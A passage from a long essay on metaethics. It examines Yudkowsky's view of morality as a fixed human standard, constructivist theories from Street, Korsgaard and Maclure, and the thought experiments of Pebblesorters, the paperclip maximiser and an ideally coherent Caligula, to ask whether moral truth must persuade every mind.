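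Ord also asked whether two successive good changes in someone's values can add up to a bad one. Suppose Mary approves today of the values she will have in ten years, and in ten years will approve of the values she will have in twenty, but today would not approve of those later values. Yudkowsky answered that this is progress, and that the ancient Greeks might well be horrified by parts of modern civilisation. But small steps can also lead somewhere terrible, as when an honest clerk starts by rounding up his expenses and ends by embezzling. If approval at each step is enough, we need some reason to think that the clerk's steps are corruption and the Greeks' are progress. Yudkowsky accepts that this is itself a moral judgment. He thinks that someone's values can legitimately change because they learn a fact, but not because they are drugged, and that both judgments come from the standard he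 already has.

If each person has a separate function, the problem of disagreement returns. Suppose that after hearing every argument, Nadia would still think it wrong to eat meat and Paul would still think it permissible. Each of them then uses "wrong" to refer to their own function. On this theory they have nothing to disagree about, yet they seem to have a serious moral disagreement.

Yudkowsky has a partial answer. Nadia and Paul don't know how their own functions would turn out, so they can't be sure that the functions differ. He says that people who argue about morality are comparing their estimates of what they would think if they knew all the facts and had a million years to consider them. That gives Nadia and Paul a reason to keep talking, and something to be mistaken about. But they really disagree only if human values would converge. If those values wouldn't converge, Nadia and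 Paul only thought they were disagreeing, like two people who argue about whether "the bank" is open when one means a river bank.

Uncertainty about one's own utility function also only partly answers the charge of infallibility. Nadia can be wrong about what her deepest values are or what they imply, but she can't discover that the values themselves are mistaken, because on this theory there is nothing beyond them for them to be mistaken about.

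In the version of the pie example in *The Meaning of Right*, one of the three people is a psychopath who insists on having the whole pie. Yudkowsky says that fairness would still be a third each. The three might settle the matter by bargaining, but that wouldn't mean they agreed about values. Yudkowsky can say this because he has already decided which function "fair" refers to. The psychopath can use the word for a different function, but the theory implies that he would then be talking about something other than fairness.

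### Moral arguments without proofs

Yudkowsky ends his discussion of fairness by saying that moral judgment is "logic all the way down". Wei Dai, a computer engineer, replied in *Morality Isn't Logical* (2012) that moral reasoning doesn't resemble logical reasoning. In a system of logic, we can check with great confidence whether an argument is a proof, and if the system is consistent, no one can later prove the opposite. Moral arguments have no such test, and people constantly overturn them with other moral arguments. For all we know, he says, someone who thinks hard about fairness is taking a random walk between conclusions, and would have reached a different one in a different mood.

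Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher at the City University of New York, defended much of Yudkowsky's position against this. Pigliucci (2013), in *LessWrong on morality and logic*, argues that Wei Dai's idea of logic is too narrow. Logic includes inductive and probabilistic reasoning, where some inferences are better than others even though nobody expects a mathematical proof. A doctor who infers measles from a child's rash and fever hasn't proved it, but she may well be right. Pigliucci also says that people's readiness to dispute moral arguments shows very little, since they dispute evolution and climate change too.

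He is right that reasoning can be good without being a proof. His comparison with climate change is less convincing, because scientists have measurements that can settle the question, even if some people ignore them. Similarly, inductive arguments about measles are reliable because doctors can find out later who had it. Wei Dai objected that we don't know of anything that could settle moral questions in this way.

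In the discussion below Wei Dai's essay, Yudkowsky replied that he never meant that people argue about morality by deriving theorems. His arguments usually appeal to reasons that he hopes his readers share. He calls a claim "logical" if it is about an abstract structure rather than a particular part of the physical universe. He claims that the reasons have an exact description, but not that anyone has found it. Wei Dai answered that if this means only that an algorithm could describe how we think about morality, the same is true of literary criticism.

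Another commenter compared moral thinkers to the Pythagoreans, ancient Greek mathematicians who had no rigorous definition of a number and, on his account, split into warring camps over whether irrational numbers existed. Later mathematicians still found exact concepts that captured most of what the Pythagoreans had been talking about, and he suggested that someone might do the same for fairness. Wei Dai accepted that this was possible but doubted that we should count on it, because human values may lack the simple structure that helped people recognise a good definition of number when they found one.

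Moral questions may have answers even without a proof procedure. As Pigliucci notes, no computer program can produce all the truths of number theory without any falsehoods, and few people conclude that number theory has no truths. The random walk is a more serious problem for Yudkowsky, because he defines a person's standard partly by the arguments that would persuade her. If Mary would come to value everyone's pleasure after hearing the arguments in one order, but only her own after hearing them in another, his definition doesn't determine which of these values belongs to her standard.

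Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2008, in the discussion that Ord took part in, that hearing the arguments in different orders might lead people to quite different conclusions, although Wei Dai suspected him of assuming that the order wouldn't matter. Yudkowsky suggested looking at every order and seeing how far the results agree. If Mary ends up opposing torture whatever order she hears the arguments in, then torture is wrong by her standard. If some orders lead her to vegetarianism and others don't, her standard may not settle whether she should eat meat. On this approach the standard is still fixed, but it leaves an unknown number of questions unsettled.

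### Where the axioms come from

Yudkowsky says that the function behind the word "better" ranks life and consciousness above paperclips. Pigliucci objects that this relies on an unstated assumption that neither logic nor physics can justify. Every logical argument needs axioms, and he thinks the axioms of morality come from the biology of conscious social animals. He agrees with Aristotle that morality makes sense for creatures with certain needs and goals, and concludes that it can't be purely a matter of logic.

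A commenter replied that Yudkowsky would agree that biology explains why humans care about this logical function rather than another. Pigliucci wasn't satisfied, because he thought Yudkowsky would then be admitting that biology is the right place to look for moral assumptions. The two positions are close, but they give different answers to the pill test. If human nature supplies the axioms of morality, a different human nature should supply different ones, and Darwin's bee-like women may be right to kill their brothers. But the women are wrong whatever their biology if biology only explains which function people have in mind. Pigliucci can avoid concluding that the women may be right by saying that the axioms come from human nature as it actually is, but then he has adopted a fixed standard too.

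He is still right that logic determines what follows from a standard but not which standard to use. Yudkowsky himself says in *By Which It May Be Judged* that people need axioms to show what they are talking about, as they do with numbers. Without humans, every logical function would still exist, including one that ranks paperclips above people, and nothing in logic would single out the one we call morality.

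### An ethic or a metaethic?

Some readers have complained that Yudkowsky states an ethic without defending a metaethic. He explains what "right" means by listing things such as happiness, survival and justice. A utilitarian or a Kantian could offer a different list, and metaethics is supposed to tell us what would make one list correct. These readers say that Yudkowsky argues mainly for a claim about humans, that our morality is the function we would reach after reflection, but relies on a general claim about what moral words refer to, that anyone's morality is the function they would reach after reflection.

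He would probably reply that nobody can do metaethics from outside every standard. In *The Meaning of Right* he deliberately alternates between talking about what is right and how brains label things as right, and he warns readers not to confuse the two. He uses "right" to mean happiness, survival and the rest. If he said instead that "right" means whatever the speaker's brain computes, he would return to the two-place function and fail the pill test.

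This explains why the general claim can't be what the word means, but Yudkowsky still needs that claim to explain how the word got its meaning. People came to use "water" for H₂O because H₂O fills our lakes, even though the word doesn't mean "whatever fills our lakes". In the same way, "right" can refer to happiness and survival because we care about them. That is a metaethical claim, and an error theorist would reject it. She could accept everything Yudkowsky says about the huge function, but the function isn't rightness if authority over every agent is as essential to "right" as magic is to "witch".

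Yudkowsky's best evidence against the error theorist is that much of ordinary morality survives on his view. People can still make moral mistakes, learn from arguments, condemn their ancestors and refuse the pill. They would have to give up the belief that a moral argument could persuade every possible mind, and he admits he can't restore it. The error theorist thinks morality can't survive without this belief, but most people who pull a child off a railway track have probably never considered whether every possible mind would agree with them.

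## Constructivism: values that follow from the standpoint of a valuer

Constructivists agree with subjectivists that nothing would have value if nobody valued anything. But they think moral truth depends on what follows from a person's values, which may differ from what she feels or believes. Kantian constructivists hope to recover the authority that Yudkowsky gave up. They argue that anyone who values anything must also value other people, so a moral argument could in principle reach every agent. Humean constructivists think what people have reason to do depends on the values they happen to start with.

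### What it means to follow

The Humean philosopher Sharon Street defined the view in *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008). By her definition, which Guardo quotes in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, something is a reason for a person to act if the judgment that it is one "withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of" the person's other judgments about reasons, which make up their practical standpoint.

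Street's example is Ann, who values counting blades of grass above everything else but sees no reason to buy a calculator. Suppose her totals have become too long to add up without one, and she can easily afford it. Then her judgment that she has no reason to buy a calculator is false. Her own love of counting, together with the facts, gives her a reason, so we don't need to appeal to any value she lacks. She would be wrong even if calculators bored her and all her friends agreed with her.

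A simple subjectivist would ask how Ann feels about buying a calculator, and she feels nothing. A subjectivist who believes in idealisation would ask how she would feel after thinking it over. The answer is a prediction about her psychology, and thinking it over might just make her sick of grass. A constructivist asks what follows from the values she has now, and becoming bored wouldn't be an inference from those values. The line between subjectivism and constructivism isn't sharp, though. Guardo counts Street as a subjectivist because, on her theory, everything still depends on what the agent values.

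Street thinks that what follows from a value depends on what it is to value something. In an example from the philosopher James Skidmore, a man says he is going to spend the weekend at the beach. He knows that the bus is the only way to get there, but he hates buses and won't take one. Yet he keeps talking about how lovely the beach will be. It is hard to believe that he really intends to go. Having an end involves seeing a reason to take the only means to it, so someone who sees no such reason is failing to do part of what having an end requires, rather than breaking a rule that others imposed on him.

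Schwartz and Velasco (2018), in *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, argue that Street's theory needs a different kind of conclusion. When Ann deliberates, she thinks about grass and calculators, not about her own reasons. Her reasoning goes like this, with her plans in the infinitive:

1. To count blades of grass.
2. Buying a calculator is necessary for counting them.
3. Buying a calculator is within my power.
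4. So, to buy a calculator.

The conclusion is a plan, not a claim about what Ann has reason to do. Schwartz and Velasco therefore propose that "Ann ought to buy a calculator" is true if and only if the plan to buy one follows from her plans and beliefs. One way to make this exact is to say that the plan follows if she buys a calculator in every possible world where all her beliefs are true and she carries out all her plans.

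This definition works for Ann, but not for people whose plans conflict. Suppose a nurse plans to work on Saturday night and to attend her sister's wedding in another city that night. She can't do both in any possible world, so it is trivially true that she robs a bank in every world where she does both. The definition therefore implies that she ought to rob a bank. Schwartz and Velasco also describe a looser version, which ranks a person's options by how well they satisfy her values and beliefs. This version avoids the absurd result, but different ways of ranking the options could give different answers.

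Their definition also makes it harder for people to be wrong. If Ann has never heard of calculators, the plan to buy one doesn't follow from anything she believes. Street relies on the facts instead of Ann's beliefs about them, so in Street's view Ann has a reason to buy a calculator whether she knows it or not.

### Korsgaard's argument

Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, gave the best-known Kantian argument, in lectures at Cambridge. Its main steps are:

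1. People can reflect on their impulses, so they need reasons in order to act.
2. A person's reasons come from her practical identities, the descriptions under which she values herself, such as "mother", "nurse" or "Catholic".
3. She could give up any one of these identities, but she needs some of them because she is human and humans need reasons. So if she values any of them, she must value her own humanity.
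4. Reasons are public, so nobody can have reasons that count only for herself.
5. So she must value the humanity of other people too.

If the argument works, the passer-by who leaves the child on the track is wrong from his own standpoint, even if he feels nothing for her. The universe's indifference wouldn't matter, because his own decision to go for a walk would commit him to valuing her.

The first step is the most secure. A dog that smells meat will usually go straight for it, but a person can wonder whether to eat it. Nagel (1996), in *Universality and the Reflective Self*, asks why the reflecting part of a person has to decide anything, when it could just watch what the rest of him does. One answer is that watching is also a choice. If the passer-by just watches himself walk away, he has still left the child when he could have stopped. Nagel also asks why such decisions need reasons,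 which imply something general. It seems that if the child's danger is a reason to stop today, similar danger would be a reason to stop tomorrow. But "always do what benefits me" is just as general as "always help people in danger", so generality does little to establish morality.

The second step may reverse the order of explanation. Suppose a nurse stays after her shift because a patient is frightened. Korsgaard would trace her reason to her identity as a nurse, but the nurse would probably mention the patient's fear, and she may value being a nurse only because she thinks patients matter. Identities can also be horrible. The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that a Mafia member's identity could require him to kill an informer. Korsgaard accepted that his code binds him in a sense. Her answer, which depends entirely on the later steps, was that if he kept reflecting, he would find that the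 code matters to him only because his humanity does, and that this commits him to leaving the Mafia.

The third step moves from needing an identity to valuing the humanity that creates the need. But hunger creates a need for food without anyone having to value hunger. The philosopher Rae Langton similarly objected that something can give value to other things without being valuable itself. In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard later put the step differently, arguing that we express the value we place on ourselves when we treat what is good for us as good absolutely, and so worth pursuing.

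This is plausible for a man who goes to the dentist because toothache is bad for him and thinks that is reason enough, but less so for a man who despises himself yet gets up every morning to feed his dog because he thinks the dog matters. Korsgaard could reply that this man trusts his judgment about the dog, and so values his ability to judge. But we can rely on an ability without thinking it deserves respect, as people rely on their eyesight to read a map.

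*A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value*, a recent article in *Dialogue*, interprets her differently. On its reading, we all value our identity as potential citizens of a kingdom of ends, rather than freedom in itself. A kingdom of ends is Kant's name for a community whose members all treat one another as ends. This interpretation would make it easier to conclude that other people matter, since a citizen has fellow citizens. But it makes the third step harder to defend, because the man who feeds his dog acts for reasons even though he may not think of himself as a citizen of any such kingdom.

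Korsgaard admits that the first three steps show at most that people must value their own humanity. For the fourth, she draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there couldn't be a language only one person could understand. She thinks reasons, like meanings, can't be private to one person. If you are tormenting a stranger and he asks how you would like it if someone did that to you, you can't hear his words as mere noise. According to Korsgaard, he has given you a reason to stop.

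But someone can understand a reason without sharing it. A chess player can see why her opponent wants to capture her queen, and this gives her no reason to let him. Rosa understands Tom's hunger because she is hungry too, but she still wants the meal. Reasons may have to be public in the sense that other people can understand them, but Korsgaard's conclusion requires that they count for everyone, and the comparison with language doesn't establish that.

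The American philosopher Alan Gewirth argued in *Reason and Morality* (1978) that every agent must claim a right to whatever she needs in order to act, and must claim it simply because she is an agent. To be consistent, she must then grant the same right to every other agent. But Rosa could be consistent by admitting that Tom has as good a reason to want the meal as she does. She would have to share it with him only if she had claimed a right to other people's help, and it isn't clear why wanting to eat commits her to claiming that right.

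### Why be an agent?

Even if all of Korsgaard's steps worked, someone could ask why they should matter to him. The philosopher David Enoch raised this objection in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). He imagines a sceptic who accepts that he can't count as an agent without certain commitments. The sceptic says he is happy to be a "shmagent", something very like an agent but without those commitments, and asks what reason he has to be an agent. The rules of chess likewise matter only to people who have some reason to play.

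The usual reply is that people can't stop being agents the way they can stop playing chess. Anyone who asks for a reason and plans to act on the answer is already an agent, so nobody can ask Enoch's question from outside agency. Enoch thinks this doesn't help, because people who can't leave a game can still play it without caring about its aims. If guards make a prisoner play chess every day, that doesn't give him a reason to win.

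Constructivists can answer that if all reasons come from within a practical standpoint, there can't be a further reason to have one, so their theory isn't defective for failing to supply the reason Enoch asks for. This seems fair, but it helps only with the kind of agency people can't escape, which is having ends and taking the means to them. The prisoner is an agent in this sense even when he loses on purpose. If being an agent also involves valuing humanity, the passer-by can reply that he isn't an agent. So the answer works fairly well for the requirement to take the means to one's ends, but not for morality.

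### Street's dilemma and the Kantian reply

Street doesn't use Enoch's objection, because she too thinks that reasons come from within a standpoint and that nobody needs a reason to have one. In *Coming to Terms with Contingency* (2012), she asks what "must" means when Korsgaard says that agents must value their humanity. It might mean that they have a reason to value it whatever their standpoint, but this would be the realism that constructivists reject. Or it might be like the "must" in "a parent must have a child". A man without children hasn't broken a rule of parenthood, because he isn't a parent. Similarly, Street says, something that takes nothing to be a reason hasn't made a mistake as an agent, because it isn't an agent.

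On her own view, valuing in itself commits people to almost nothing in particular. Their reasons come from the values they find themselves with, and if they had started with completely different values, they would have had completely different reasons. They can criticise any of these values, but only by appeal to the others.

*Context, Intersubjectivism, and Value* (Maclure, 2020) quotes Street's further claim that people's reasons would also change if "mere causes" radically changed their values. Her theory therefore fails the pill test. After the passer-by swallows the pill, his standpoint favours leaving the child on the track, so he has reason to leave her there. His only mistake was to swallow the pill, because he still wanted her to live when he took it.

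Kantians have replied that Street's dilemma leaves out a third possibility. She accepts that people have reason to take the necessary means to their ends, as in the case of Ann and the calculator. But some things, such as being alive and having a certain amount of freedom, are necessary for pursuing any end at all. Everyone who has an end therefore has a reason to want these things. The reason is categorical, in the sense that it doesn't depend on which ends a person has, and it doesn't require any values outside the agent. Street needs the principle about means to say that Ann is making a mistake, but if she accepts it, she can't say that the Kantian project is incoherent.

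This is a good answer to the dilemma, but it doesn't produce much of a morality. Even someone who plans to kill himself has to be alive to do it, but that gives him a reason to live only until then. A woman who jumps in front of the train to push the child clear has an end that doesn't require her to survive. Kantians hope to extend the list of universal means, perhaps to include life under fair laws. But a tyrant needs only his own freedom, and it may help him if nobody else has any. To show that he should care about theirs, Kantians need a further argument, and it would have to be better than Korsgaard's or Gewirth's.

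Kantians also object to Street's view. Carla Bagnoli argues that the purely formal kind of Humean constructivism can't make sense of ethical judgments meant to have authority over everyone. People who condemn torture usually mean that it is wrong whatever the torturer cares about. Bagnoli is probably right about what they mean, but, as an error theorist would point out, it doesn't follow that their judgments have that authority.

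### One conclusion for every standpoint

Street makes one exception to the rule that nothing interesting follows from every standpoint, which is constructivism itself. She argues that evolution makes moral realism very hard to believe, and she thinks everyone has conclusive reason to accept this argument. If she is right, even realists should become constructivists by their own standards.

Guardo argues that Street can't consistently say this, because she is also a constructivist about epistemic reasons, the reasons that bear on whether a belief is true. Street's argument assumes that we should believe a conclusion if the claims we accept make it very likely, and that we should choose between scientific theories by their simplicity, clarity and explanatory power. Guardo imagines a woman called Shannon who usually follows the first rule, but not when the conclusion would make her severely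 depressed. Shannon is odd, but she still has beliefs. If Shannon's reasons for belief depend on her standpoint, as Street thinks, Street's argument may give her no reason to change her mind.

Street could avoid the inconsistency by accepting that some reasons for belief bind everyone. But she would then have to explain why no reasons for action do, and answer Cuneo's argument that either both kinds of reason bind everyone or neither does. Guardo prefers to give up the claim that constructivism follows from every standpoint. He doesn't think the loss is serious, since actual realists, unlike Shannon, accept the rules that Street's argument needs.

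Constructivism might also undermine itself. If it is a claim about people's reasons, then by its own account it should be true only from certain standpoints, and a realist can say it is false from hers. Street's exception was supposed to prevent this. Guardo answers that constructivism explains what makes claims about people's reasons true but doesn't itself tell anyone what to do, so it isn't one of the claims it explains.

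### What every human standpoint might have in common

For each person *p*, let *C*(*p*) be the set of conclusions that follow from *p*'s standpoint and the facts. We can think of a shared human standard as the conclusions that belong to *C*(*p*) for every human being. Korsgaard believes that the conclusions shared by all possible agents include the duty to value humanity. Street believes that all possible agents share almost no conclusions, but humans could still share many. She says that any similarities in human reasons depend on contingent similarities in people's starting points and on "the existence of a shared human nature".

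A truth can apply to every human being and still be contingent. All humans need vitamin C in their food. Most mammals make their own, and so would we if our distant ancestors hadn't lost the ability. But a sailor with scurvy who says he doesn't need any is wrong, even if the whole crew agrees with him. If every human standpoint favours saving the child, the claim that we have reason to save her would be true in the same way. Each of us could be wrong about it, and none of us could change it by disagreeing. But it would not apply to a creature with a different starting point, and even Korsgaard's critics can accept that much.

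Whether human standpoints have such conclusions in common is partly an empirical question. For a constructivist, agreement between people with different values counts as evidence that they do, even though it is weak evidence of a shared utility function. One passer-by might save the child because he loves children, another because she believes God commands it, and a third because he wants people to admire him. So humans may share more conclusions than starting points. Some of this agreement will be fragile, since the third passer-by might leave the child if he thought nobody would find out.

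Rosa and Tom present a different problem. It may follow from Rosa's standpoint that she has reason to take the only meal, and from Tom's that he has reason to take it. Each can accept both claims, so they could agree completely about everyone's reasons and still not know who should eat.

Many standpoints may also be too vague to settle what a person has reason to do. Walden (2018), in *Practical Reason Not as Such*, imagines a man called Igor who lives in a culture of honour and has just been insulted. We would expect a constructivist to say that Igor has a reason to challenge the man to a duel. But on Street's theory this follows from his concern for his honour only if a duel is necessary to keep it, and it isn't. He could humiliate his enemy in some ingenious way, or persuade his neighbours that duelling is stupid. Because Street counts a judgment as correct unless it conflicts with the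 person's other judgments, it could be correct both that Igor has a reason to fight and that he doesn't.

Walden thinks the solution is to include features of people that are neither values nor part of reasoning as such. One is the set of social habits they have absorbed, which work rather like grammar. Igor has learned to see a duel as the only serious response to an insult, so in his situation it really is the necessary means. Another is having a body. For a human who wants to drink a cup of tea, the problem is how to get the tea to her mouth, so she doesn't begin by considering telekinesis.

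The second feature is encouraging for a shared standard, because all humans have bodies that bleed, get tired and can be in only one place at a time, and so may share many reasons that some other rational creature would lack. The first is less encouraging, since Walden expects large differences between cultures to produce equally large differences in people's reasons. It also makes Igor harder to criticise. If a friend tells Igor that he has a reason to make a joke and walk away, Walden's theory implies that the friend is wrong as long as Igor can't take the idea seriously. It seems more natural to say that the friend has noticed something Igor missed.

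### The standpoint of a society

Maclure tries to make constructivism less individualistic. He accepts most of Street's theory, including the idea that morality began as evolved solutions to problems of cooperation. But he thinks she neglects how people later argued, protested and claimed rights, gradually producing values that no individual had invented. He calls this historical intersubjectivity, and compares values to money and soccer tournaments. The philosopher Kate Manne uses "intersubjectivism" for the view that some of our reasons come from social practices like these.

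Maclure's main example is Canada's treatment of Indigenous children. The government took them from their families and sent them to church-run boarding schools, which forbade them to speak their own languages. Hardly anyone now thinks this was acceptable. Maclure says Canadians changed their minds because Indigenous people resisted and demanded recognition, not because Canadians had a sudden moral insight or followed an abstract procedure.

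That may be good history, but a realist can accept all of it. Most geologists rejected continental drift for about fifty years and changed their minds only after a long fight, but the continents were moving regardless of who won. Maclure admits that he hasn't refuted realism, but he thinks his explanation is simpler because it doesn't require moral facts that exist independently of minds.

The example also raises the question of whether the schools were wrong before most Canadians thought so. Maclure doesn't have to say that the majority is always right, because he combines his view with coherentism, which holds that a moral judgment is justified if it fits well with other judgments we are confident about. For example, he argues that if a society already lets patients refuse life-saving treatment, and lets doctors keep dying patients unconscious until the end, it would be inconsistent to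 forbid a competent patient with an incurable disease to ask for help to die.

The same method applies to the schools. Canadians in the 1950s generally thought that loving parents should bring up their own children, so their values already counted against the policy. Indigenous parents were also part of the society, and nobody had to persuade them that the policy was wrong. On this account, the protests made other people face something that was already true. Maclure accepts that once people hold a set of values, they discover much of what follows from it. But he thinks that basic principles such as equality came from struggles like this one, and a society that had never developed any such principle might have no values by which to condemn the schools.

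His theory does explain why morality isn't up to any one person. A father who thinks it is fine to beat his children can't make it fine, any more than he can make a banknote worthless by ignoring it. Maclure says that moral rules give people some reason to comply even if they don't want to. But it is hard to see where this reason comes from if nothing in the father's standpoint supports it. He has a reason to avoid prison, but that isn't a moral reason. If society's standpoint can give him reasons that his own doesn't, Maclure has dropped the part of Street's theory that explained why people's reasons apply to them.

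The theory also does not lead to a single human standard, because different societies have had different struggles and the results may not agree. Maclure concedes that his view would give us no way to criticise a society whose members were all consistently cruel. He replies that real societies always contain disagreement, so critics can usually find something in them to appeal to. This is true of most injustices people have actually fought, but it depends on some people in the society happening to be decent.

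### Contingent but not arbitrary

Our values can depend on where we happened to start without being arbitrary. If a mother had conceived a month later, she would have had a different child instead of her daughter, and she would now love that child. Her love for her daughter is therefore contingent, but she could give many reasons for it, and learning about the timing gives her no reason to love her daughter less.

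By contrast, a juror who found out that he voted to convict only because he was hungry should worry that he made a mistake. He was trying to determine whether the defendant did it, which didn't depend on him and had nothing to do with his hunger. Realists think our values are more like the juror's verdict, and constructivists think they are more like the mother's love. So the contingency of our values is a serious problem only if they are supposed to match something independent of us, which constructivists deny.

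The American philosopher Julia Driver goes further and argues that a Humean can find reasons that apply to all social beings. In passages that Bagnoli quotes, Driver says that people who discuss morality have a strong interest in being intelligible to one another, so they need to correct for their own position, much as we call a distant tower tall although it looks small from where we stand. She also suggests that it may be psychologically necessary for humans to treat other people's well-being as at least some reason to act.

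This could help Rosa and Tom. If they want to discuss who should have the meal, they can't each just say "me". They have to use terms they can both apply in the same way, such as who is hungrier or who ate last, and once they do, they may find an answer both can accept. Bagnoli objects that theories like Driver's recognise that moral judgments aim to be universal, but don't fully justify that aim. An interest in being understood gives people a reason to talk in impartial terms only for as long as they want to keep talking, and Rosa may be hungry enough to stop talking and eat the meal.

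## What the shared standard means for minds that do not share it

Rosa and Tom disagree about the meal, but both know what hunger is like and care a little about each other. An agent could reason as well as they do and care about neither of them. If that agent walked along the railway path, saw the child and left her on the track, he would have acted wrongly by the shared human standard. It is harder to say whether he would have made a mistake. We rarely need to ask this in everyday arguments, because the people we argue with already hold most of our values, and among them a standard that everyone accepts looks just like one with categorical authority.

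### Minds with other values

Yudkowsky's *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008) describes a species that cares above all about making correct heaps of pebbles. The Pebblesorters can't say what makes a heap correct, though they feel sure about small ones, such as 23 and 29. A leader called Biko declared a heap of 91 correct, and his followers built many more. Over the following centuries, educated opinion turned against 91, and the Pebblesorters scattered all these heaps, including Biko's original heap of 91 different gemstones. Later, two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957, which ended when a philosopher put a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19.

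A human reader can see that Pebblesorters approve of heaps with a prime number of pebbles, which rules out 91 (7 × 13) and 1,957 (19 × 103). So they make real mistakes, correct them by argument and gradually come to agree, much as humans did about slavery. Some of their philosophers, the Heap Relativists, say that opinions about heaps have only drifted from one fashion to another. They are wrong, since 91 was never prime. But the Pebblesorters' progress gives nobody else a reason to make heaps. This weakens Michael Smith's appeal to moral convergence, because a species can converge on the answers to its own question even if that question matters to no other species.

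Most Pebblesorters expect that an intelligent enough machine would see at a glance which heaps are correct. A reader who commented on the parable agrees that the machine would easily notice the primes. It would then understand the Pebblesorters' standard better than they do. But if Biko had built the machine to make heaps of 91, understanding the standard wouldn't give it a reason to stop.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar point in 2003 with an imagined machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. He later defended the orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Unlike the Pebblesorters, the paperclip maximiser has no culture, no arguments about what to value and perhaps nothing like a conscience. It could still be an expert on human ethics, if only to predict what people will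 do. A commenter on the 2013 essay *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* says that the machine knows what is moral and "just doesn't care".

The aliens in Yudkowsky's dialogue *Is Morality Given?* (2008) are more like us. Subhan, who thinks morality is a preference, describes Space Cannibals who never break an oath but think killing is fun. When one of them is condemned to death for driving through a traffic light, the others bid for the right to tear out his throat. No fact or argument would change their minds. Obert, who thinks morality is independent of preferences, says they would be mistaken if they landed on Earth and started cutting human throats. When Subhan asks which step of their reasoning is wrong, Obert guesses that they have "a bad axiom."

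Subhan then asks whether humans might have the bad axiom. If the aliens can be wrong in a way that no argument could reveal to them, then so can we, and perhaps murder is right. Obert admits that this is possible but thinks it unlikely. His admission isn't absurd, since it is also possible that we are all dreaming. But he needs a reason to think our axioms are better than the aliens', and he offers only that we evolved, by luck, in line with moral truth. He withdraws this as soon as Subhan scoffs. Yudkowsky says that neither speaker represents his own view.

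The Space Cannibals value honour, so we might still hope to reason with them by appealing to it. The American philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined someone we could not reason with in this way, an ideally coherent Caligula who wants only to make other people suffer as much as possible. Caligula knows all the facts and his aims never conflict. Vividly imagining his victims' pain only helps him choose more painful tortures. Street accepts that he would have no reason to stop, because on her view reasons depend on starting values. She argues that this is easier to accept once we see how unlike any human being he would have to be. We would also still have every reason to lock him up.

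Real psychopaths are often impulsive and bad at getting what they want, so they hardly count as ideally rational. In "Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care" (2010), Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser gave moral dilemmas to psychopathic offenders, other offenders and people with no criminal record, and found that the three groups judged them in much the same way. Unlike an alien, a psychopath learned the word "wrong" from the same people as everyone else, so he can't easily claim to mean something different by it. His case also shows that a human standard need not motivate every human. We can judge him by it, but if he has no concern for others even after reflection, it may give him no reason he recognises.

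### Persuasion and truth

Yudkowsky argues in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008) that minds like these are bound to be possible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A mind is a physical system, and accepting an argument is a physical event in it.
2. For any physical system that accepts a given argument, there could be a similar one that rejects it.
3. So no argument would persuade every possible mind.

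To illustrate the second premise, he imagines a machine in which a transistor puts out +3 volts when the machine accepts an argument. We could build another machine with a trapdoor under the transistor. At the crucial moment, a little grey man climbs out and changes the output to −3 volts, however good the argument is.

Yudkowsky also argues that a trillion bits could specify about two to the trillionth power different minds, so a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false. This argument is less convincing, because a large number of cases doesn't guarantee an exception. For example, none of the infinitely many even numbers above 2 is prime.

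If the lack of an argument that persuades every mind ruled out moral truth, it would rule out truth in every other subject too. *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* points out that some possible minds would reject basic rules of logic, and others would expect the opposite of what experience suggests. Suppose we draw four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. A standard rule from the French mathematician Laplace gives a probability of 5/7 that the next ball will be red. A mind with different starting assumptions could obey all the laws of probability and arrive at 2/7. If told that its method had always failed, it could answer that this was a good reason to expect success next time. We don't conclude from this that there is no fact about what is in the barrel, so we shouldn't conclude that there is no moral truth just because some minds would reject every argument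 for it.

People who worry about Caligula usually aren't worried about machines rigged to reject every argument. A commenter on the 2013 essay notes that a "universally compelling" argument could mean one that persuades any mind at all, or one that persuades any sufficiently sane and intelligent mind. Physics may well have arguments of the second kind, and Korsgaard thought that ethics did too. A machine rigged to say no can't refute her, because its reasoning is broken.

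Another commenter asks why we shouldn't also call the paperclip maximiser insane, since it fails to reach true conclusions about morality. But it may reach all of them and still make paperclips. We could define a sane mind as one that also cares about what is moral, but then we would learn nothing from hearing that all sane minds are moral.

Caligula also differs from the mind that learns backwards. That mind will keep expecting white balls and drawing red ones, so it fails by its own standards, while Caligula's predictions are as good as anyone's. The comparison with science shows that moral truth could exist without persuading everybody, but it doesn't identify anything that Caligula gets wrong.

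Moral realists might say that he gets the moral truth wrong. Carlsmith asks what they should predict. If reason puts people in touch with moral truths that don't depend on them, we would expect intelligent aliens and machines to agree with us eventually about ethics, as they would about arithmetic. Many realists make a weaker claim, that such minds would know what is good but might not be moved by it. Unless realists add a moral realm beyond nature, Carlsmith finds this claim hard to distinguish from Yudkowsky's view, since Yudkowsky also expects an intelligent machine to know what humans mean by "goodness". Realists and Yudkowsky would still disagree about whether the machine has learned a truth that binds it or only a truth about our standard.

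### One word or two?

Suppose the quickest way to reach the child on the track is to run through a heap of 13 pebbles. A human says this is right. A Pebblesorter says it is "p-right" to leave the heap alone, meaning that this serves the cause of correct heaps. These claims don't contradict each other. The human can see that 13 is prime, and the Pebblesorter can see that the child will die and that humans call this bad. They could agree about everything and still fight over whether to run through the heap.

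Yudkowsky uses "right" for one fixed standard, so he says without qualification that the Pebblesorter does wrong. He also says humans are better than Pebblesorters because humans care about sentient lives. He thinks a perfectly informed Pebblesorter would agree, since it would know what "better" means. It would also say that Pebblesorters are p-better, and it would keep sorting pebbles.

On a relativist reading of the same case, each side has its own word, and ours has no special status. *What Is Harman Style Relativism* quotes a passage in which the American philosopher Gilbert Harman compares moral judgments to judgments about grammar. Some people believe the grammar they grew up with is the only correct one. Harman thinks most of their claims about grammar are still true, because we should interpret them as claims about their own dialect. They go wrong only when they say speakers of other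 dialects are making mistakes. If moral claims work the same way, "killing for fun is wrong" is true when we say it, but we shouldn't accuse the Space Cannibals of an error.

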